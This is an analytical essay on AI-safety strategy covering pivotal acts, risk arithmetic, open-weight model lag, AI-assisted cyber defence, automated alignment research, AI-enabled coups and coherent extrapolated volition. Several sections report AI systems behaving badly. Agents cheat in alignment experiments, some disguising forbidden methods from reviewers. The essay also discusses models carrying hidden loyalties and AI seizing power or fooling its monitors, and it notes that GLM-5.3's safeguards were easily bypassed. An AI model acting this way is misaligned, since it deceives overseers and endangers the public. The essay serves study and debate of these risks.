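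Whether any of this is fast enough depends on how much time remains. In late 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. On that forecast, going from an open letter to audits and a communication channel with Beijing in five months is a promising start. If Amodei's figure of six months is closer to correct, most of the time will have passed by the time the first board committees meet to review their companies' compliance.

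The Democrats, who pressed hardest for regulation in September, won both houses of Congress on 3 November. This makes a binding American law more likely, though Trump could veto one. The result may also weaken his position abroad. An economist quoted by CNA thought he now had less room to deliver what he had promised Xi.

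## Whether a safe AI could be strong enough, and whether its maker's lead would last

The choice between one decisive act and many smaller improvements depends partly on what governments will agree to. It also depends on how soon others catch up with the leading AI developer, whether safe AIs can protect people from unsafe ones, and whether AIs can help solve alignment before they become dangerous. Measurements from 2026 are relevant to the last three questions.

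### The arithmetic

Suppose that n developers reach a dangerous level of capability, and that each has a chance p of causing a disaster that nobody can undo. Each then avoids disaster with probability 1 − p. If their chances are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five developers each carry a 20% risk, the total risk is about 67%. A decisive act reduces the number of developers adding to that risk. If the first developer to get there stops the other four, only its own 20% remains. Gradual improvement reduces the risk from each developer, and if better methods and defences cut it to 2%, the total for all five is about 10%. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

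| Developers (n) | Chance of disaster for each (p) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 67% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% |

To match the decisive act, the gradual approach has to cut p, the risk from each developer, to about 4.4%. It then has to keep cutting p, because the number of developers, n, won't stay at five. Building an AI of a given ability takes less computing power every year, so more developers will be able to do it. Fifty developers at 2% each are almost as dangerous as five at 20%.

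The formula also favors the decisive act by assuming that it works and adds no risk. In practice the first developer would be using its AI in a hurry, for something much larger than anything it could rehearse, and its own p would probably rise. Yudkowsky would accept a risk of just under 50%, which is better than 67% but far worse than 10%, so the comparison depends largely on whether p can fall as low as 2%.

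The 67% figure also assumes that the five developers fail independently. But AI developers hire from one another, read the same papers and train similar systems on similar data. If all five relied on one alignment method that worked either for everyone or for no one, the total risk would be 20%, the same as for a single developer, and stopping the other four would not reduce it. Real developers are probably somewhere between these two cases. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared method is useless and all five fail, and that otherwise each fails independently 11% of the time. Each developer still has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, but the total risk falls from 67% to about 50%.

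Shared methods therefore weaken the case for cutting n. They also make p harder to estimate, because five developers who all find their systems safe may be making the same mistake. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) describes how this could happen when AIs do the safety research. The AIs share training data and often the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the people who check them share biases. Several studies that seem to confirm one another may then provide little more evidence than one study would.

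The probability p is the chance that a developer loses control of its AI, multiplied by the chance that everybody else then fails to contain it. If the first is 20% and the second is 10%, p is 2%. Alignment research aims to reduce the first, and defence the second. The length of the leader's head start determines whether anyone could hold n at one.

### How long a lead lasts

The leading AI companies have very short leads over one another. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In early 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta released models within nine weeks of one another that all scored between 155 and 157 on this index. The margins of error were much larger than the differences between the scores.

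Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Four months corresponds to 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from no more than a year earlier. This trend could raise the number of developers from five to fifty, although running a model takes much less computing power than training one.

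The gap is wider in hacking, where it matters more for safety. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute added that this did not show whether open models would also match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By October, the next Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had nearly matched them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

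These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares public tests with private ones, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so four months would be closer to eight. Part of that difference may be an artefact, since people who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosts, whose bugs can make the models look worse than they are. The figures also start from the day a company releases a model, so a company that kept its best model to itself would have a longer lead than anyone outside could measure.

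Yudkowsky expected a window of three months to two years, and the measured gaps fall towards the short end. This supports his claim that followers arrive soon after the leader, but it is a problem for his plan, because a few months leave hardly any time to align a powerful AI, choose an act and carry it out.

A short lead could still matter a lot if AI made research much faster. If the leading company's AI sped up its research tenfold, five months of work would equal more than four years at today's pace. But a rival five months behind would soon have an AI that could do the same, so the leader would have to use its advantage almost immediately, which is what Critch fears.

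The clearest recent evidence about AI developers' leads comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. They had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", though both companies said the public was in no immediate danger.

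This is discouraging for a company that hoped to win by secretly breaking into everyone else's systems, because its closest rival would have found weaknesses of its own at about the same time, without copying. Without dates, outsiders can't tell whether the companies were days or months apart. They also can't tell whether the companies found the same weaknesses, and one case involving two very similar companies can't establish a rule. Rivals had also had a hint that an AI could make such a search worthwhile. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

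Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend this research. They seem to have continued. In their statement, they repeat the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two of the leading AI companies are therefore relying on Yudkowsky's premise about restraint.

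Someone who expects leads to be short should change their mind if one company stays clearly ahead for a year or more while AI does a growing share of its research. Evidence that followers keep up mainly by copying should also sway them, since better security could then lengthen the lead. Each further case of two companies independently reaching the same dangerous ability within a few months should worry anyone planning a decisive act.

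### Whether defence can hold

Byrnes has doubts about defence even if careful developers solve alignment, because other people can still build an AGI and lose control of it. He expects the good AGIs to be at a disadvantage, because attack may be easier than defence and because the law and their owners' caution limit what they can do.

His view has some historical support. According to *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, attackers have often won because they needed only one success. Physics may make defence even harder in extreme cases, since it is fairly easy to release a lot of energy in one place but very hard to build anything that can withstand a nuclear explosion.

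The limits on the defenders also undermine the hope that good AGIs will win through greater numbers or a head start, since extra resources help only if the defenders are allowed to use them.

The usual remedies leave gaps. Better cybersecurity blocks one route of attack but leaves biological attacks and physical sabotage possible. A more resilient society can recover from one plague or blackout, but an AGI can keep attacking. Coordination would help a lot, but it has to include the careless developers who caused the problem. Byrnes therefore suspects only drastic measures would work.

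The argument is strong if the bad AGI is about as capable as the good ones when it first appears, but it might be weaker. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a misaligned AI may attack while it is still weaker than its opponents, because it misjudges its chances or wants something much smaller than the whole world. A failed attack would teach the defenders something and would probably persuade people to trust their own AIs with more. Byrnes treats law and public opinion as fairly fixed obstacles, but a frightening failed attack could change both. This works only if the early attacks are survivable, which seems more likely for hacking than for engineered disease.

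### A lead spent on defence

Anthropic ran something like a small trial of this in 2026. By April it had Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a comparable model.

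People disagree about how large the lead was. AISI considered Mythos one of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began, but GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was another. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models did and called the launch "a fantastic PR move".

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May the partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outside experts and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated serious, and found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as Mythos had rated them.

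Repairing the flaws was much slower, and this, rather than the AI, now limited the defence. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, many of them volunteers, who had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. Schneier found the low number suspicious and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had already explained that most of the usual 90 days for a repair remained, that it was probably missing patches nobody had announced, and that the maintainers were overloaded. The explanation about overload is plausible, because companies that used a weaker Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

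In June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By late August over 100 companies were warning in an open letter that defenders had only months left (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). They had less time than that, because models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived by September, about five months after Anthropic announced it (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In simulated tests, attackers could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques 64% to 100% of the time. GLM-5.3 is also open-weight, and AISI points out that nobody can withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it.

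Firefox's developers publish fixes in its public code before the update reaches users, which can help attackers. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Defenders therefore have to get a fix to users before an AI can use it to build an attack.

Some precautions help even before a fix is available. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs. According to AISI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI.

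Project Glasswing supports each side on a different point. Byrnes's worry about trust looks somewhat overstated, because some 200 organisations let an AI search their software within about two months, though this takes much less trust than letting an AI control a power grid. His point about rules looks right, because defenders had to check each flaw, report it privately and wait for a volunteer, while attackers had to do none of this. The lead gave defenders perhaps five months, in which they fixed a large number of flaws but far from all of them. If standard precautions would stop most attacks, then defence at this level of AI is mainly a matter of getting people to take precautions they already know they should take. That problem suits a gradualist approach, though people have failed to solve it for decades.

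The cryptographic weaknesses can be fixed more completely, because there are already standards the findings don't affect. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move their systems to those standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The rest of the internet has to do the same before somebody else repeats the discoveries.

The most useful measure to watch is probably how long it takes to protect most users after a flaw is found, compared with how long an attacker's AI needs to exploit it. If defenders are still faster once attackers have equally good models, Byrnes's conclusion will look too pessimistic, at least for software. If large numbers of organisations that follow good practice start being breached, the gradualist case will be weaker. Neither result would be strong evidence about biology, where people can't protect themselves by installing an update.

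### Whether AI can help before it is dangerous

Yudkowsky denies that a weak pivotal act exists, but a weak AI might still help people solve alignment. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. With such an AI, people could do everything they would have done without it, but much faster. However, an AI that good at alignment research might not be safe to use.

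The best evidence that AI can already help is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, and had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train each one out of a small open model. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier literature, proposed a method, trained the model on one chip for about half an hour, checked the scores and tried again. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the small model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

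The agents made progress on all ten. Their best methods closed 96% of the gap between the original and perfect scores for reward hacking (gaming a measure of success instead of doing the task), 82% for deception and only 26% for sycophancy. The improvements carried over to a test the agents didn't know about, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed something, after about six hours on average. The comparison somewhat favored the agents, because the people got one attempt while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, so the agents would get extra attempts in real use too.

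The most relevant result for the debate is a smaller one, in which Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Some gradualists propose a chain in which each AI aligns a somewhat stronger successor, and this experiment is an example of one step. It was an easy step because the two models were only two points apart on Epoch's index, the early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

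Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an earlier success on a different problem. Nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a model without giving it the correct labels. They recovered 97% of the difference in performance between a baseline and a model trained with the labels, at a cost of about $18,000.

These tasks all have a score, and Chen and colleagues chose theirs for that reason. An agent that can measure its progress can try things until something works. Nobody has a reliable score for whether a future AI is secretly planning to betray its makers, or whether a line of research will matter for systems that don't exist yet. Yudkowsky could accept every result so far and reply that the agents have fixed the failures people can see, while he expects to die from hidden ones.

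Some agents cheated even when their work was scored. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky result, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the winning methods involved cheating. Researchers at the organisation Arcadia Impact had more trouble with similar experiments. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, which often gave researchers the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly, and the scores they were raising often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve.

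AIs do much worse when they have to judge research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research on which experienced researchers had strong preferences, and asked AI models to pick the better one. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to tell from chance, including those of some models among the best at other work. Claude Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time on 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

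With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the models' ranking means little. A reader of *TASTE* objected that both people and models were too rushed, estimating that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A bigger problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Agreement was just 53% before Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their views and kept only the confident answers. An AI that disagreed with the experts might in principle be right about something they missed, but a score near chance is not evidence of that.

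That 53% is a problem for Christiano's gradual approach, which relies on research being easier to check than to produce. If experts hardly agree on which proposals are promising, they may not do much better at judging the finished work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that poor judgment here could be disastrous even if no AI attempts sabotage. People would use AIs to build a case that the next AI was safe, nobody would be able to spot the errors in it, and they would confidently deploy a badly misaligned AI. Human research has such errors too, but AIs would produce far more research and would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

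AI is currently useful for the parts of alignment research that people can measure, but it hasn't shown much ability in the parts that require judgement. Christiano would still expect the measurable parts to lower p somewhat, and they probably do. Whether p can fall from 20% to 2% depends more on the parts that require judgement.

A better version of TASTE would carry out the proposals and see which ones produced useful results. Another good test would hide errors in a body of safety research and ask AIs to find them. If AIs did well on both while developers could still reliably catch them cheating, Yudkowsky's claim that useful AIs are already dangerous would be much harder to defend. His case would be much stronger if good judgement about research appeared only in models that could also fool the people monitoring them.

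## Who would hold power afterwards, and what the extra time would be for

Suppose a company gets a powerful AI to work safely and uses it to shut down every other AI project. By the next morning it has wrecked equipment in dozens of countries, some of it belonging to armies and intelligence services. No government agreed to this, and none can be sure what the company will do next.

### The first days

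One of Critch's commenters argued that every government would then treat the company as an enemy. Unless the company's AI could defeat all the world's militaries, these governments would destroy the company, rebuild the chip factories and go back to developing AI, in a world more inclined to race than before. To keep society from collapsing, the AI's owners would probably also have to become a government or get existing governments to go along with them. The commenter doubted that an AI able to do all this safely would be much easier to build than a fully aligned superintelligence. If so, the plan loses its main attraction, which was that an AI built for a limited task would be easier to align.

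Yudkowsky answers that anyone who can send nanomachines to find and melt GPUs can probably make them melt other things, or show convincingly that they could. This might well deter an attack, but only because the company would have a weapon that no state could match, which is roughly what the critic feared. Yudkowsky also says the difficulty of a pivotal act includes whatever the people who carry it out must do to keep things from falling apart immediately afterwards. That is fair, but it makes the act much larger than "burn all GPUs" suggests.

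Other defenders look for acts that would leave governments with no opponent to fight. An AI might win the world over with propaganda, or release machines that destroy GPUs but do little else, and that are extremely hard to get rid of. The critic replied that people would find ways to evade the machines, and that controlling public opinion worldwide amounts to ruling the world.

Another defence is that results matter more than permission. One defender thought it would obviously be right to release a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. The usual approval and distribution would take at least a decade, and a great many people would die in the meantime. Perhaps releasing it would be right, but its makers would have no special power once it was out, whereas anyone who stopped all AI projects would have to keep stopping them.

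If a state backed the company, the act would be less dangerous, since the company's own government would protect its staff instead of arresting them. Other states would still see a rival that had just disabled their AI projects, and some of them have nuclear weapons. A coalition would have fewer enemies, and if it included all the major powers, the act would be hard to tell apart from the enforced halt that MIRI now wants. Without that much support, the company or state would need enough power to ignore everyone who objects.

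### Power that needs no followers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people might get that much power. Even dictators have always depended on soldiers to fire when ordered, officials to carry out decrees and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. AIs that could do all this work would remove that check.

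A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AIs that obey only one person. A company executive might train AIs that appear to serve every customer but are secretly loyal to the executive, and those AIs could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help build. Or a few people might keep the most capable AIs to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems better than any opponent could.

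Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AIs to refuse to help with coups, have them checked for hidden loyalties, and protect them from tampering by senior staff as well as outsiders. They also want developers to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups. They say governments should require these measures, set rules for the official and military use of AI, and make sure legislatures have enough expertise to oversee AI projects.

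A company that adopted these safeguards could hardly carry out a secret pivotal act. The act requires abilities that nobody else has, and an AI willing to use them against other people's property when the company's leaders order it to. An AI trained to refuse illegal seizures of power ought to refuse a pivotal act too. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was preparing to save the world or to rule it, and some of its own staff might not be sure either.

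The case is weakest against someone who, like Yudkowsky, expects the alternative to be extinction, because people would survive a tyranny and might one day overthrow it. But using AI to attempt a coup also makes it easier for the AI to seize power for itself. The plotters have to trust their AIs with force, and they can't easily have many people monitor the AIs while keeping the plan secret.

Sharing powerful capabilities is risky too, because each group that gets its own copy of the AI could lose control of it. This raises n, the number of developers in the earlier arithmetic. Requiring several groups to approve what a single copy does would guard against a coup while adding much less to that risk. It would be slower, though, and the company and government leaders it is meant to restrain would have to accept the rule. Davidson and colleagues hope they will accept it early, while none of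 them knows who will end up ahead.

### The case for strong policing

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to accept very concentrated power. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed in their effects. Nobody has drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, which he attributes to luck. An atomic bomb happens to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, a few angry people could have destroyed many of the world's cities.

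Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

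Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the destructive few. That is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Changing minds would not help much, because some weapons would need only one willing user, and he guesses that halving the group would lower the risk by just 5% or 10%. He therefore thinks general protection requires policing that can stop almost any individual and global governance that can restrain any state. A race to superintelligence could be a reason for such global governance if it forced the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

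To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. AIs would watch the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. In theory, a single superpower could meet his requirement for governance if it were dominant enough to impose a rescue plan on everybody else in an emergency. Imposing such a plan comes close to a pivotal act by a state.

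Bostrom also doubts that people could wait until the danger was obvious. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. A worldwide surveillance system would take years to build, and a black ball might appear with only days of warning. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to unlock it would reduce the danger. Starting carefully in calm times might also pre-empt a worse project launched in a panic.

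Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. More importantly, he says little about the drawbacks of the remedy and does not judge whether it would be worth them. One drawback he mentions is that the remedy might prevent anything better from ever replacing it, a danger he had also seen in a bad singleton. In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

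The argument supports less policing for AI than for a bomb that anyone could make in a kitchen, because governments can watch data centres instead of people for as long as training a dangerous AI takes large numbers of chips. If ordinary computers were one day enough, governments would need something much more like Bostrom's tags to stop people from training one.

Bostrom worries that nobody could stop a catastrophe, while Davidson and colleagues worry that a few people could gain unchecked power. Both favour making dangerous powers depend on the consent of several independent groups. A company acting alone and in secret would not have that consent, even if its intentions were good.

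### Whether the act ends the danger

Some acts would only postpone the danger. In an online discussion of nuclear strikes on every chip factory in the world, one participant said the strikes would not count as pivotal, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to run AGI on existing computers. Another answered that if AI were otherwise going to kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would be pivotal, because it would give people five to twenty times as long to solve alignment.

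Early AGI might not be able to secure even that much time safely. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders, partly because this looks easier than giving them good values and partly because people who run AI projects like power. If progress is fairly slow, these AGIs won't be able to invent nanomachines, so their owners would have to hack rival projects and then monitor everybody to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate into nuclear war. A critic of pivotal acts cited the computer worm Stuxnet as a discouraging precedent for such hacking. It probably took two states to build and targeted one well-understood system, yet by the best estimate it destroyed only about 10% of Iran's centrifuges.

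The owners might also become too afraid to act. More and more people would then have AGIs that could improve themselves, and any of those people could order an AGI to hide, build its own factories and attack when ready. Herd compares this to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. Players in a repeated game can punish betrayal, but here the first to attack would probably win and leave nobody to retaliate. He expects the worst person to attack first, because decent people are slower to risk mass destruction.

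A commenter saw a contradiction in this. If the first attacker wins, the attack must have stopped everyone else, so a pivotal act was feasible. Herd agreed that a winning attack and a pivotal act need the same abilities, but he worried that well-meaning people wouldn't use them, or would put the act off until it had become even bloodier. After more discussion he changed his forecast, and now thinks the first groups with AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before others catch up, even if it is risky.

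Herd's scenario assumes that attack is much easier than defence and that an attacker can prepare unseen. The nuclear powers have so far avoided war with each other, but he points out that there are only nine of them. He hopes the first governments to have AGI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium, and share the benefits widely enough for other countries to accept it. They would use their AGIs to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible while they worked out how to give an AI good values. They would then launch a sovereign AI before somebody cruel took control.

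### Hurrying without rivals

Even under a perfectly enforced moratorium, people have reasons to rush. Thomas Cederborg illustrates this in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* with a scenario similar to Arbital's fifty copied researchers. A group of people keep improving a method of enhancing their own minds, testing each new version on only a quarter of the group as a precaution. They build a limited AI that copies them into computers, keeps them all sane and permanently removes the threat from every rival project, so they have unlimited time. A majority can vote to launch a sovereign AI, and can also take away a member's vote if the enhancement goes wrong.

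The most recently enhanced members then notice that the latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes, in which case the sovereign AI will never protect what only they care about. A well-known design for such an AI already exists, and nobody has found a serious fault in it. The changed members therefore have reason to push for a launch before anyone examines the design properly. They are also the most capable people there, and probably the most persuasive. They could truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous, because the next enhancement might produce a powerful mind with alien values that hides the change.

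The design might still have a terrible fault. Cederborg's example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In this version, a simulated parliament settles their disagreements. The proposed procedure turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, so Cederborg thinks an AI that carried it out faithfully would be far worse than extinction. Nobody noticed the problem for years, even though the proposal was fairly prominent. Enhanced people might not have noticed it either, because building an AI that reliably pursues a goal takes different skills from judging whether the goal is good. Similarly, an engineer who can put someone on the Moon may be no good at predicting how that will affect society.

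Ordinary voters could face the same pressure. Suppose launching a sovereign AI requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and the group that holds this majority is shrinking every year. Its members may vote to launch their preferred AI while they still can, even if they would otherwise have waited to study it.

Better rules could prevent some of this. The limited AI could refuse to launch anything for the first fifty years, whatever the vote. That would remove the reward for rushing in the first year, but it might only move the rush to the fiftieth. Cederborg chose the details to show that such a path exists, and he doesn't claim that it is likely. He goes too far when he says that people must rule out every path of this kind before they can think it safe to neglect research on what an AI should aim at, since no plan for the future could pass that test. But his practical conclusion,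 that people should start looking for faults in the proposed goals now, holds if a rushed decision is at all likely. Each fault they find makes a later mistake less likely, even if they never find a good goal.

### When to stop waiting

Extra time is useful only if people can do something with it and can tell when they have done it. The simplest plan is to wait until somebody solves alignment. Herd and MIRI both have something like this in mind, and it gives researchers a definite job. But somebody has to certify the solution. *TASTE* found that safety researchers often disagree even about which research proposals are promising, so they might well disagree about whether a proof of safety was good enough to risk the world on.

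Solving alignment would also leave unsettled who holds power, or make that problem worse, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is the tool someone would need for a coup. The policing would have to continue too, because knowing how to build a safe AI doesn't prevent a careless person from building an unsafe one. Bostrom counts a vulnerability as closed only when people can afford to stop the technology from doing unacceptable damage, or when they can no longer make the technology. By that standard, the danger would end when defences worked against unaligned AIs, which might be long after the first aligned AI is built.

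Enforcement might also break down before the wait is over. If, to use invented numbers, it has a 2% chance of breaking down in any year, it has about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.5% raises this to 86%.

Some people argue instead that nobody should have godlike power until humans are much wiser. They think humans have safety problems of their own, because clever talk and bad philosophy can lead them to strange beliefs. Enhancement might help, but Cederborg's scenario shows that the process that makes people better judges may also change what they value. It is also unclear who could decide that enhanced people had become wise enough, since they would be judging themselves and nobody else could follow their thinking.

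This condition is also the easiest to postpone for ever, because people can always be wiser. One participant in a debate about moratoriums feared that never building a superintelligence would be a catastrophe too, since humanity would lose its chance of a utopia. Another thought it far too early to worry about that, because people hadn't been working on the problem for even a million years.

The remaining answer is to let a legitimate body decide. That body could consider the technical evidence and people's readiness together, and nobody would have to define success in advance. In the discussion under Herd's essay, one reader preferred an AI that takes instructions from something like a UN commission to one with fixed values. The reader thought that people don't agree on which values are right, and that values built into a superintelligence might be impossible to change. The reader also thought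 that nobody can foresee all the side effects, just as the inventors of the industrial revolution didn't foresee climate change. A commission could correct its mistakes as long as the AI kept obeying it.

A public body is vulnerable to Cederborg's shrinking majority, and to capture by whoever most wants control of it. It would have some protection if irreversible decisions required broad agreement and extending the delay required much less. The body would also need to exist before the act, with its own access to the AI and a real power to refuse. Otherwise the company or state that had just overpowered everyone else would choose its members, write its rules and decide whether to obey it.

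## Competing pictures of a successful outcome

A body that could hold back AI until the world was ready would still have to decide which outcome to prepare for. Some people hope for an AI that works out what humanity would want and then does it. Others hope for centuries of debate, a balance among many powers, a rapid end to disease and poverty, or no superintelligence at all. These futures differ in who would be in charge, and some would leave far more room than others to correct a mistake.

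### The least that success requires

Carlsmith sets a lower bar for success than most. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* starts from the goals of preventing AIs from taking over in a way that flagrantly goes against what their makers and users want, and giving people access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as radical abundance, an end to disease and extremely good advice. He would accept some losses, such as AIs that run 10% slower, and he thinks even a large sacrifice of benefits could be worthwhile if it made a takeover much less likely.

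Carlsmith distinguishes between avoiding, handling and solving the alignment problem. People avoid it if they prevent an AI takeover by never building superintelligent agents, as they are doing now. They handle it if they build such agents and still prevent a takeover, even if they can only keep the agents in a locked box. They solve it only if they also gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence and can get a significant share of those benefits from the agents themselves.

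None of this requires an AI that shares human values. Carlsmith used to think alignment meant learning to build AIs that people could happily trust with almost unlimited power, but he now thinks that standard is wrong. He still wants more than Yudkowsky, who asks only for an AI that can safely do one enormous job.

He uses "access" to mean only that people could have the benefits if they chose to. He would still count the problem as solved if a totalitarian regime used superintelligence mostly for harmful ends. This definition is convenient for researchers because it separates their job from everyone else's, but it also means the world could turn out terribly even if they succeed completely.

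### An AI that does what humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes what someone asks for from what they want, and applies this distinction to humanity as a whole. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request without getting him the diamond he wants.

The AI Yudkowsky proposes would model every living person and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would then act where those wishes agreed. A strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people's distant future selves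 would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

Yudkowsky offered this procedure as a starting point. The AI would use it to find out what humanity wanted to run instead, which might be another AI, a legislature or nothing at all. Two days after writing the essay, he noticed that he had confused this starting point with a description of a pleasant world, and he declared the essay obsolete, though close to right.

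Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, everyone alive would have a say, and the programmers would get no extra votes. The programmers would still choose how the AI extrapolated people's wishes, and Yudkowsky admits that this choice could have a huge effect on the outcome. The AI would be a sovereign that nobody could overrule once it was running. MIRI's 2017 strategy therefore left questions about the best long-run future until after a task AI had made the world safe.

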